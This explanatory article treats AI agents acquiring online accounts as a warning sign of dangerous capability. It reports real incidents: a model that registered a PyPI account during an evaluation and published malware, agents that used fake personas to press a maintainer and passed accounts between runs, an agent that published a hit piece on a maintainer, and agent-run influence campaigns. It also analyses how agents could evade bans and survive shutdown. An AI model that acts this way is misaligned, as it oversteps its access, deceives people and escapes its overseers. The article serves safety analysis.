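# Online identities acquired by AI agents as a warning sign of dangerous capability

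## What counts as an agent acquiring an online identity

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Much of what people do online requires an account, so an agent that works online soon needs accounts too. An agent acquires an online identity when it obtains an account, an email address or a domain name without authorisation from the person or organisation it works for. It can then publish, write to strangers and perhaps spend money under a name that nobody is accountable for. This ability may also be a warning sign, because it may appear before abilities that are dangerous in themselves, or form part of them.

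### The identities behind a small software package

Publishing a small software package, a bundle of code that other people can install with a single command, is an ordinary job. Python packages usually go on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. In the official tutorial, the Python Packaging User Guide's *Packaging Python Projects*, the code amounts to one function that adds 1 to a number. The rest is packaging, and several of the steps concern the publisher's identity. The publisher fills in an author's name and email address, and can add links to the source code and to a page for reporting bugs. The publisher then creates a registry account and must verify an email address before uploading anything. Finally, the publisher creates an upload token, a long password meant for programs, which the site displays only once.

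So even this job draws on several identities:

- An email address, on which the others depend. PyPI and GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, both ask for a valid one at sign-up. npm, the equivalent registry for the language JavaScript, accepts no packages from a user who has not verified theirs.
- A registry account. Under the terms that PyPI (2025) sets, a new user must give an email address and a username. A real name is optional, and a free account needs no payment details. New users must also turn on two-factor authentication, a second proof at login such as a short-lived code, under a rule that PyPI's *2FA Enforcement for New User Registrations* (2023) introduced. The requirement has covered all users since 1 January 2024, as Fiedler (2024), in *2FA Required for PyPI*, announced.
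- A code-hosting account, so that others can read the source and suggest changes. GitHub's sign-up asks for little more than PyPI's does.
- Perhaps a domain name for the project's website. A new holder who does not confirm their contact details within 15 days will probably lose the use of the domain, according to ICANN's *FAQs* (ICANN is the body that coordinates domain names). Under the rules in ICANN's *Keeping Registration Data Accurate* (2023), the company that sold the domain must also suspend or cancel it if the holder knowingly gave false details.
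- Perhaps a payment method. The package itself can go out for free, but a domain costs money, and a paid GitHub plan requires billing information.

The checks on free PyPI and GitHub accounts do not establish who the owner is. Confirming an email address shows only that somebody can read the mail sent there. Two-factor authentication protects an account from thieves by checking that whoever logs in holds the same second secret as whoever set up the account. A know-your-customer (KYC) check would confirm the owner's legal identity, but neither service requires one to open a free account.

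The terms of both GitHub and PyPI include the rule "You must be a human to create an Account", and both forbid accounts registered by bots. GitHub does allow what it calls machine accounts, which are used for automation. A human must set up the account, accept the terms, provide an email address and take responsibility for what the account does. PyPI is stricter and allows machine accounts only if they predate the features that replaced them, such as upload tokens. Software can therefore publish on either site as long as a person takes responsibility for the account.

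### Granted and acquired identities

That person, or their organisation, is the agent's principal, the party that the agent acts for and that answers for it. An account is a granted identity if the principal opened it for the agent or authorised the agent to open it, and an acquired identity if the agent obtained it without the principal's authorisation. The sign-up can look the same in both cases.

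Nobody would call it a safety incident when a developer gives an agent an upload token so that it can publish her small library on PyPI. She registered the account with her work email address, accepted the terms and set up the second factor. The agent uploads the package and, a month later, a fix. A user who finds a fault can write to the developer and get an answer, and she can cancel the token if the agent starts uploading rubbish.

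The other case, which is real, occurred while the AI developer Anthropic was testing its model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model obtained an email address, used it to register a PyPI account, and published a malicious package to get the fictional company's computers to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems took it down. Anthropic discovered the incident only when it reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs.

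Both publishers gave PyPI much the same information, including a working email address, a username and some files. The developer knew that her account existed, could close it and would hear from anyone it harmed. Anthropic could do none of this because it did not know about the model's account. That is why the model's identity counts as acquired. The malware made the case worse, but the identity would still have counted if the model had published the tutorial's harmless function instead.

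It is sometimes unclear whether an account was authorised, because most instructions do not mention accounts. "Publish this package" plausibly includes permission to open the account that publishing requires, while "find out why the tests fail" does not. Anthropic's prompt is better read as not authorising a PyPI account, because a principal who believes there is no internet connection cannot have authorised an account on the internet. One could still argue that nothing ruled out using PyPI, since the prompt did not limit where the model could look for the hidden text.

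A principal's authorisation is separate from the service's permission. An agent that fills in the registration form on its developer's orders holds a granted identity, even though the account breaks the rules of both PyPI and GitHub. Granted identities can still be harmful. If a fraudster has an agent open fifty accounts, all fifty are granted. Acquired identities deserve separate study because they leave victims, services and courts without the person they would otherwise look for.

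An agent works unattended when no person carries out or approves any step between the start and end of the task. If someone has to click the confirmation link or pay the fee, the agent is not unattended. An unattended agent may still be authorised. For example, if a developer tells an agent to open an account and leaves it to work alone, the agent is unattended but the identity is granted.

### Identities that last

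Most agents run for the length of a task and then stop. A persistent identity is an account, address, domain or linked set of these that an agent, or later copies of it, can still use after the task ends. Both the account and the means of getting into it have to survive. In the Python tutorial, beginners practise on a separate test registry that occasionally deletes accounts and packages, so an account there is a poor candidate for a persistent identity. An account on the main registry may last for years, but a later copy of the agent cannot use it without the password or token.

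Agents have already passed accounts on in this way. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its hacking exercises had been acting against real people and organisations online. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had made, and agents in later runs found and used those accounts without having to open their own.

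Reputation is the trust that others give an identity because of its age, history or endorsements. A registry account that has published sound code for three years has a reputation that an account created this morning lacks. In the AISI case, an agent tried to get around the need for reputation by using several invented people to press an open-source project's maintainer to approve malicious code it had proposed. The maintainer refused. This was an attempted Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence in a system by controlling many identities that appear independent. Such an attack works only as long as people believe the identities belong to different people.

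### Capability, propensity and access

To open an account, an agent needs capability, propensity and access. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, propensity is what it tends to do unasked, and access is what the agent is allowed to reach, such as the open internet, a phone line or a payment card.

Access is in principle the easiest to establish, since people set it, but they can be wrong about it. AISI deliberately turned on internet access to see what the models could do at their best, while Anthropic mistakenly believed it was off.

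Capability is fairly easy to show and hard to rule out. If a model registers an account without help in one run, it can do so at least sometimes, on that service as it stood that day. A failure proves much less, because a model that seems to lack an ability in testing might display it with different prompts, further training or more tools (Karnofsky, 2024, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*). If an agent fails to open an account because the network blocked it, the result is evidence about the network rather than the agent's ability.

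Propensity is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what the model believed it was doing. In July 2026, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned. It concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the model was reckless, meaning inclined to keep pursuing a task even where this could do harm. The facts about the PyPI account had hardly changed between the two assessments.

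A single incident also can't show a model's propensity, meaning how often it would act this way. Anthropic therefore rebuilt parts of the scenario as a simulation. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The drop is unlikely to reflect a loss of skill. Anthropic is still wary of the numbers, since a model that correctly identifies a simulation may act differently when the target is real.

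### Precursors, thresholds and tripwires

A precursor capability is an ability, not necessarily harmful in itself, that tends to appear before a dangerous one or forms part of it. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each dangerous capability down into precursors, ranking them by how close they are to a "red line", and telling government institutes about each one as soon as a developer's internal tests find it. Their employer, the safety organisation Apollo Research, presented the idea in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) as a way to make existing capability thresholds workable.

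One half of the definition can hold without the other. Opening accounts might be part of a more dangerous ability. For example, an agent capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), meaning that it can gain resources, run copies of itself and adapt to obstacles without human help, would presumably need accounts with providers that rent out computers. Or the skill might merely develop at about the same time, as another result of general competence with a browser. Stopping the agent from getting accounts would hinder the dangerous ability in the first case, but would only remove the warning in the second.

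A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed in advance to add safeguards or halt. Karnofsky calls this an if-then commitment. If a model has a given ability, its developer must have given protections in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. His example is a model that could guide a malicious amateur through producing a weapon of mass destruction. Tests are usually easier than the dangerous task itself, so he suggests leaving a buffer by acting when a model approaches the threshold, and a good precursor would provide that buffer.

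Karnofsky calls the dangerous ability itself a "tripwire capability", but the word "tripwire" is more useful if it refers only to an observable event, chosen in advance, that triggers a set response. For example, a monitoring system could detect within minutes that a test machine had registered an account no employee requested. Whether a model can maintain accounts for weeks without help is a question about its level of ability, which a developer needs tests to answer. AISI came close to having a tripwire. Its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped every run within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had written a rule about accounts.

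### Three questions and a four-step scale

Whether acquired identities are a warning sign involves three questions: whether agents can obtain and keep accounts without help, whether they do so unasked, and whether either fact deserves a formal threshold with a commitment attached or only attention. Evidence on one does not settle the others. A model might be very capable of acquiring accounts but almost never inclined to do so unasked, which would reassure its developer about accidents but not about customers with bad intentions. Or every leading model might be able to open an account, in which case a threshold set at that ability would not distinguish between them.

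"Can agents do it" is also too coarse, since opening an account and running one for a year are very different feats. The following scale is this reference's own device, not an established measure:

1. The agent opens one account with help. A person supplies something it lacks, such as a phone number, a payment or a click on a confirmation link.
2. The agent opens one account alone, from the blank form to a working login.
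3. The agent keeps several accounts alive over weeks. It has to store the credentials where a later session can find them, answer requests such as the 15-day check on a new domain, and pay whatever falls due.
4. The agent earns trust with them. Other people rely on the identity because of its record: they install its package knowing who published it, or accept its changes to their own code.

The steps describe only capability, so each result needs a note of whether anyone asked for the account and what the agent had access to. The PyPI incident belongs at step 2. The package was installed 15 times, but the incident does not reach step 4 because nobody relied on the account's record when installing it. Anthropic believes the one victim it describes, a security company's automatic scanner, treated PyPI packages in general as safe to install.

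The AISI incident is harder to classify. The agents ran several identities and handed some on, which goes beyond step 2, but the activity lasted only from 25 to 28 July, rather than for weeks. One agent also attempted step 4 without having passed step 3. Its accounts were too new to have any record, and a human reviewer rejected the attempt.

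## How accounts lead to more accounts and to a reputation

An agent can use an email address to get the other accounts that a software package requires. On much of the web, each account an agent holds makes another easier to get. Accounts also become more valuable as they build up a reputation.

### From an email address to a rented computer

Services differ in what they ask for, but the usual order looks like this:

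| What the agent holds | What it usually takes to get | What it helps to get next |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A form, sometimes a phone number | Accounts on most sites, and new passwords for them |
| Phone number | A contract or a prepaid card | Accounts on sites that text a code, and a way back into a mailbox |
| Accounts on well-known sites | An email address, sometimes a phone number | Logins on other sites that accept them, and a public record |
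| Payment method | A bank or card company's identity check, or some cryptocurrency | Domains, rented computers, paid plans |
| Domain name | Contact details and a payment | A website and further email addresses |
| Rented computer | An account and usually a payment | A place to run and to keep passwords |

Anyone who controls a domain can create email addresses on it, and so can start again from the top of the table. A rented computer gives the agent somewhere to run that does not belong to its principal.

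The same links help an agent keep its accounts. When a user forgets a password, most services send a reset link to the email address on file, and many email providers let users recover the mailbox itself with a phone number. An agent that has lost the password to a registry account can therefore get back in as long as it still has the mailbox. If it loses the mailbox, it may also lose each account that depends on that mailbox the next time it forgets the password or faces a security check.

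In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 went only a short way along this chain, from an email address to a PyPI account. Payment is usually the hard step, because banks and card companies run identity (KYC) checks. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay about agents that copy themselves to new machines, describes a user called Alice who tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent does so with her login while she sleeps. Alice granted the agent that identity, and an agent without such a user would need its own hosting account. According to the essay, the technical steps are well within current models' ability and some hosting is free, but an agent would probably have to raise money eventually. Agents have so far tried to earn money in ways ranging from gig work to issuing cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail, and reported successes are hard to tell from advertising.

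### What the agent has to store

A person who runs two accounts remembers most of what they need. A language model starts each session without any memory of the last one, so whatever a later session needs must be in a file that it can find and read. For a set of accounts, that means at least:

- the passwords, upload tokens and recovery codes, and the secret behind each second factor;
- a list of which address recovers which account, and of what falls due when;
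- a record of who each account claims to be and what it has told people.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit shows why an agent would need a record of its personas. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the university posted AI-written comments, without members' knowledge, on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The team wanted to measure how persuasive language models are. The abstract of its paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites the danger that malicious actors could use such models to manipulate public opinion. The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025 and called it unauthorised, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

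The accounts invented personal details in their comments. In examples from 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account wrote as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, more than two decades earlier. Another wrote as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Each such comment commits the account to an age, a job or a past, and any reader can check the account's history for contradictions.

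People created the accounts in this experiment and, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025), reviewed the comments before posting them. The experiment is therefore no evidence that an agent could open and run dozens of such accounts alone. It is good evidence, though, that a model can write a believable persona, and the personas did persuade people. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 1,783 comments and 137 "deltas", the mark a poster gives to a commenter for changing the poster's view.

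OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, stores agents' memory in plain text files. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the programmer Scott Shambaugh reprinted the main file of an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The file sets out the agent's character and opinions. It also includes the line "Each session, you wake up fresh," followed by a statement that the files are the agent's memory and instructions to read and update them.

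Such files are tiny. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive at about 50 kilobytes. Even with a history and a to-do list, the total would be around a millionth the size of a large model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and would take about a second to upload. Passwords for a few dozen accounts would barely increase the size.

An agent can therefore move its identities to a new machine easily, provided it copied the files before losing the old one. MJ Rathbun's operator ended the persona by deleting the machine it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). An account can survive such a deletion, but a later agent can do little with it without the files.

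### How a stock of accounts grows or shrinks

Agents also lose accounts when services ban them. Whether an agent ends up with many accounts or few depends on how its gains compare with its losses. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this.

Suppose that an agent opens *a* new accounts a week and loses a fraction *d* of the accounts it has. If it has *N* accounts this week, then next week it has

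*N* × (1 − *d*) + *a*.

The number of accounts stops changing when the weekly loss, *d* × *N*, equals the weekly gain, *a*, which happens at *N* = *a*/*d*. With two new accounts a week and a weekly loss rate of 10%, the agent levels off at 20 accounts. Starting from none, it has about 13 after ten weeks and almost 20 after a year, and it never exceeds 20 unless the weekly gain or the loss rate changes.

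Suppose the agent opens accounts only with the help of those it already has, and each existing account leads on average to *g* new ones a week. If the weekly loss rate is *d*, the number of accounts is multiplied each week by 1 + *g* − *d*, so it grows only if *g* is greater than *d*. At *g* = 12% and *d* = 10%, the factor is 1.02, and ten accounts become about 28 in a year. If *d* rises to 15%, the factor is 0.97, and ten accounts fall to about two.

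An agent might well do both, opening two accounts a week from scratch and more with the help of old ones. If *g* is below *d*, its stock settles at *a*/(*d* − *g*). With *g* at 12% and *d* at 15%, the stock settles at about 67 accounts, compared with 13 if the old accounts gave no help. Raising the loss rate from 15% to 20% would cut the stock from 67 to 25. Extra enforcement therefore has its largest effect when the two rates are close.

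The Zurich experiment gives a rough real-world loss rate. Reddit's automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other users, according to a copy of 404 Media's article on the website Administrata. That left 13, which heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gave as the total. If the team opened all 34 at the start and the experiment lasted about 17 weeks, the filters removed around 5.5% of the remaining accounts each week. If the team opened some later, the true rate was higher. The experiment can't be used to estimate *g*, because people opened the accounts.

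Real rates would not stay constant. Services limit how many accounts can come from one place, a brand-new account may not help much in opening another, and phone numbers and domains cost money. Growth of 2% a week would eventually slow, but whether growth starts still depends on how *g* compares with *d*.

### Bans that hit linked accounts together

The model treats each loss as a separate event, an assumption that favors the agent. Suppose an agent has 20 accounts on one service, and the service has a 10% chance of catching each of them in any week. If the service bans only the accounts it catches, the agent loses two a week on average and replaces them. If all 20 share a recovery address and the service bans every account that shares an address with one it has caught, the agent keeps its accounts only when the service catches none of them. The chance of that is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so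 the agent has an 88% chance of losing every account in the first week, even though the service is no better at spotting fake accounts.

Linked bans do more damage than independent ones, even when the average loss is the same, because an agent that relies on old accounts to open new ones can't recover after losing them all. Suppose an agent has ten accounts, each with a 10% chance of being banned in a given week. If the bans are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one week is one in ten billion, so the agent will nearly always have some left to build on. If the accounts are always banned together, the agent has only about a 1 in 240 chance of getting through a year.

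The help that raises *g* can also make the agent easier to detect, because it tends to leave a trace. A recovery address, a payment card or a shared login ties the new account to the old one in the service's records, so the more an agent's accounts help each other, the more links the service can find.

Both kinds of enforcement happened in the Zurich case. Spam filters removed well over half of the accounts, and the experiment continued with the rest. After it became public, Reddit banned all the associated accounts, as its chief legal officer confirmed in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. But the researchers had already owned up, so Reddit did not have to work out which accounts belonged together. A service that has to guess will sometimes ban innocent people who share an office network or a family computer. A service also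 sees only its own accounts. If GitHub bans all of an agent's accounts, the agent can start again with its mailbox and domain, though losing the mailbox would set it back more.

### How the xz-utils attacker earned trust

So far each account has counted as one unit, whatever its age. But a single trusted account can be more useful than a thousand new ones for getting other people to run one's code. The best-documented example, which involved no AI agent, is an attack on xz-utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use.

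Lasse Collin looked after xz-utils as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, and more followed. In the spring of 2022, two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, began to complain on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems, and on 29 June wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces what came next:

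- By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly.
- On 18 March 2023, Jia Tan published a release for the first time.
- On 19 January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to a place under Jia Tan's control.
- On 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in.

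Another programmer, Andres Freund, reported the backdoor on 28 March 2024. By then it had reached test versions of the Debian and Fedora operating systems.

The people who pressed Collin to give way were probably invented. The security journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. An account under another probably invented name, Hans Jansen, supplied a change in 2023 that the backdoor later needed, and returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the new version. The attacker also had trouble keeping the false details consistent. Jia Tan's work appears once under the name Jia Cheong Tan and once under a different email address, and the timeline suggests that the attacker may have briefly forgotten which fake address to use.

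Even in hindsight, Jia Tan's early patches appear sound. Collin had good evidence about Jia Tan's past conduct but none about Jia Tan's intentions. Maintainers can hardly avoid relying on such evidence. In a busy project nobody has time to audit every patch, so maintainers go by a contributor's history, according to an article about AI-written contributions to Fedora on the security news site LinuxSecurity. Some people fake that history with less effort than it takes to write sound patches. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) reports that in June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation warned of users who inflated their standing on GitHub by interacting with discussions and code proposals that were already closed.

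### Identities that vouch for one another

The xz attacker used a long record and a crowd of supporters, and each tactic has its own body of theory. The theory of false crowds starts with *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the attack its name. The paper concerns peer-to-peer systems, networks of computers that store files or do work for each other. Such a network may keep copies of a file on several machines in case one is faulty or hostile, but this gives no protection if a single machine is posing as all of them. Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to certify identities, a large network can't in practice rule this out.

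A computer in such a network has two ways to check a newcomer. It can set a test, or it can take the word of others that it already trusts. For a test to work, one machine must be unable to pass it twice at once. An example is a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve and almost none to check. Douceur proved two limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. A test easy enough for an old laptop lets a machine 50 times as powerful pass as 50 users.
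- Everybody has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise a single machine can pass it, free its resources and pass it again, with no limit on the number of identities.

Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does little to stop an attacker. If *q* accepted identities are enough to vouch for a new one, an attacker who has got *q* identities accepted can vouch for as many more as it likes. If the honest participants check identities at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present one identity for every *q* honest participants, or 20 identities when there are 100 honest participants and *q* is five.

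GitHub and PyPI each have a central authority that can close any account on the site. But neither ensures that a person has only one free account, so Douceur's results still largely apply. Websites accept new users one at a time, at any hour, and effort-based tests fail under exactly that condition. Maintainers who are reassured when several people endorse a change are judging it by how many accounts vouch for it. The invented supporters in AISI's test exploited this habit, and one of them posed as an independent reviewer (Gooding, *UK Cyber Test*).

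Douceur's recommended defence is an agency that certifies identities, and many systems rely on one without their operators realising it. For instance, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that assigns those addresses, and a change in that organisation's policy can weaken the network even if the network itself is unchanged. By the same reasoning, a website that identifies users by email address relies on email providers to limit the supply of mailboxes, but providers give them out readily.

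### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

A cheat can also use many names one after another, dropping each once it has a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this affects a community where everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

They used a repeated game in which players are paired at random each round and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, neither gets any. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

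When players can't change their names, everyone can cooperate all the time, because the others will punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, collect the 2 points and come back under a new name. Nobody can tell this player from an honest beginner, so trusting beginners rewards cheating.

The solution is to treat all beginners badly. Established players cheat beginners part of the time, and beginners put up with it. A good name then becomes worth keeping, because a player who took a new one would be treated as a beginner again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying one's dues". By their formula, in a large community where a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat beginners in about 58% of their encounters, which lowers the average score from 1 to about 0.95. That 5% is a pure loss, and it falls mostly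 on honest beginners. They also proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better once players make occasional mistakes or a few of them are malicious.

Dues take many forms. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's payment to clear before sending goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. Traders of collectible cards expected the person without a reputation to mail their card first. In open source, a beginner gets small jobs and slow reviews, much as Jia Tan did.

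Friedman and Resnick considered two substitutes. One is an entry fee for each name, which works if everyone values money about equally. If some players care a hundredth as much about a given sum as others do, a fee high enough to deter them will keep the others out. The other substitute is a pseudonym that each person can get only once for a given community. An intermediary issues it using a cryptographic technique that prevents the intermediary from learning who received which pseudonym. This removes the need for dues and keeps people anonymous, but every applicant must first prove their true identity to the intermediary. An agent has no such identity of its own and would have to borrow a person's.

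### Why waiting costs software little

Making newcomers earn trust discourages bad behaviour only if earning it is a burden, as it is for people. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account spent more than two years writing patches and answering email to gain the trust of one small project, and could not have done the same for a hundred projects at once. This limit is about the same for everyone, since nobody has more than 24 hours in a day.

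Waiting is much less of a burden for an AI agent than for a person, because the agent doesn't have to run while an account ages. Its files can sit on a disk, and a scheduled task can start it for a few minutes a week. If a forum lets people post only after their accounts are 90 days old, an honest newcomer misses three months of conversation, while an agent with 50 accounts pays only to store some text. Agents do need computing power if newcomers must do useful work first, but several copies can do that work in parallel and overnight. An agent's time is like the rich player's money in Friedman and Resnick's analysis, since a delay long enough to deter the agent would drive away everyone else.

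An agent waiting for an account to age could lose it at any time. At the 5.5% weekly loss rate estimated from the Zurich case, only about one account in a thousand would last the 28 months that Jia Tan needed. Quiet, helpful accounts would presumably last much longer than accounts that argue with strangers about politics, but an agent that wants one old account may have to start with many. The agent also needs someone to keep paying for the model that runs it, and its principal may switch it off long before the account is old enough.

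In February 2026 the agent called MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. Willison's note of 12 February 2026 describes the agent's reply, which linked to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. Shambaugh analysed the agent's GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the roughly 1,100-word post eight hours into that stretch.

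The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said that the agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to find and fix faults in scientific software, answer comments and write a blog, and to schedule all this for itself. After that, the operator said, most messages to it were a few words long, such as "respond how you want", and the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. These claims can't be checked, because the only logs cover what the agent did on GitHub. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The speed and volume of the writing favour the first explanation, but the second remains possible given the operator's anonymity and six-day delay in coming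 forward.

The operator seems to have granted MJ Rathbun its accounts, having set it up to use them. This made little difference to Shambaugh, who could not find out who was responsible until the operator chose to write to him. He argues that reputation can't discipline agents at all, because they are easy to edit and can be copied endlessly. The case partly supports this. The agent published an apology but kept offering code to other projects under the same name, and the bad publicity never attached to a person. But the publicity does seem to have prompted the operator to come forward, and the agent stopped soon afterwards, so reputation still had some influence on the human behind the agent, even an anonymous one.

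In the same month, an agent used its record on one project to introduce itself to the maintainer of another. Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket who also maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun", which described itself as an autonomous AI agent. It said that OpenClaw had accepted more than six of its code contributions and that it was looking for important projects to work on. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), Socket called this "reputation farming" and warned that agents able to submit huge numbers of contributions could set up later attacks on important software.

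How much a person steered Kai Gritun is unclear. The account's claim to be autonomous proves little, because a person could have written the email or put the claim in the agent's instructions. Seeking work on well-known projects isn't suspicious by itself, since ambitious beginners often do it. Six accepted changes to a project about AI agents is also a short record, though Jia Tan had only four patches in xz-utils, after almost six months, when Jigar Kumar's complaints began.

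## How acquired identities could lead to large-scale harm

The incidents so far have been small. Acquired identities would matter far more if they helped an agent survive being switched off, slip code into widely used software, defraud or sway many people, or work with other agents over long periods.

### Agents that pay their own way

The idea of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) comes from ARC Evals, now called METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its first public report, in 2023, the group warned that if agents kept gaining resources, copying themselves and improving, the damage might be impossible to predict or limit. It set 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file to giving an open model further training. An agent was unlikely to be capable of ARA unless it could do almost all of them, and agents built on the versions of Claude and GPT-4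 available then completed only the easiest.

The testers gave the agent accounts for several of these tasks: one for making phone calls, one for renting Amazon's computers, and an email account and debit card for an exercise in tricking a volunteer student out of a password. The agent had to set up its own Bitcoin wallet, but that doesn't require signing up with anyone. The pilot therefore mainly measured what an agent could do once it had accounts. Even so, one agent never got its fake login page online because it kept clicking on the wrong part of a hosting company's website.

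An agent that supports itself has to earn the money it spends, rent a machine, install itself there and restart when something breaks. To do this, it needs accounts that its principal can't cancel. An acquired identity lets it open such accounts and keep running without anyone's consent.

In the 2023 scenario, the agent copies its own model, whose weights are huge and closely guarded. *Personality Self-Replicators* argued in March 2026 that an agent could instead copy only its small text files and pay a model company to run the model. Such an agent depends on more outsiders. The essay lists four ways to shut it down: its host can close the server, the model company can refuse its requests, someone can cut off its money, or someone can exploit flaws in its software. The first three usually involve closing or restricting an account. Losing any one of these accounts could stop an agent that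 has only one of each kind, but an agent that opens replacements faster than companies close them can survive those three measures, which is the race between gains and losses described earlier.

Agents also need more identities when copying is cheap. One commenter on the essay imagined a parent agent with one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, then enough to buy about 500 million tokens (the small chunks of text that model companies charge for). The parent could give all of it to one copy or give a hundred copies 5 million tokens each, and its lineage would survive if just one copy learned to earn enough to cover its costs. But if the hundred copies shared a hosting account, a single ban would shut them all down.

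The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses: scams, phishing, spam and stolen computing power, well short of catastrophe. But viruses can be hard to eradicate. Police from eight countries took down the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year. Copies of an agent that survive also pass on any edits to their files that helped them survive, so a population of agents could become harder to remove without anyone intending it.

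In a reply to a comment, the essay's author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%. One reason was that only a few companies then sold models good enough for long tasks, and they could cut the agents off. That reason is weaker now that people have run account-opening agents on freely downloadable models in the influence campaigns described below.

### Trusted contributors and fraudsters

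In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides harmful code in software that other people already install. An identity is useful for this because of its history of contributions, as Jia Tan's was. An agent might build such histories on many projects at once, but an attacker who steals a maintainer's account gets its history immediately.

Fraudsters need accounts in bulk and already get them without AI agents. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts that someone created in bursts with a script, mostly in Pakistan, and then left dormant. Meta believes they were meant for later scams and left to age so that they would look legitimate. The script gave many of them Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would use, which helped Meta find them. An agent could choose better names, but the supply of accounts is already large.

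Receiving and moving money is a harder problem for fraudsters. Meta divides a scam into five stages: gathering people, devices and means of payment; preparing accounts and domains; winning the victim's trust; taking the money; and laundering it. AI now helps at every stage, but Meta found that nobody had automated the whole sequence. The remaining obstacles include setting up a convincing business that can receive payments and moving the proceeds through the financial system, neither of which an agent could overcome just by acquiring more email addresses.

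### Influence campaigns run by agents

In September 2026, the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built hundreds of agents on Chinese open models. The agents reportedly opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with political posts. The reporters relied on security researchers and on US officials who spoke anonymously and who called the campaigns crude.

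A longer reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes the Iranian campaign. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, spread anti-Republican memes and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts.

This closely matches a case that Meta had published three weeks earlier. Meta removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, whose invented owners included students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed them. This is probably the same network, but Meta's claims are much more modest. Meta mentions AI only as the source of some of the content and does not say how the accounts were created, and one person could open 35 accounts by hand in a few days.

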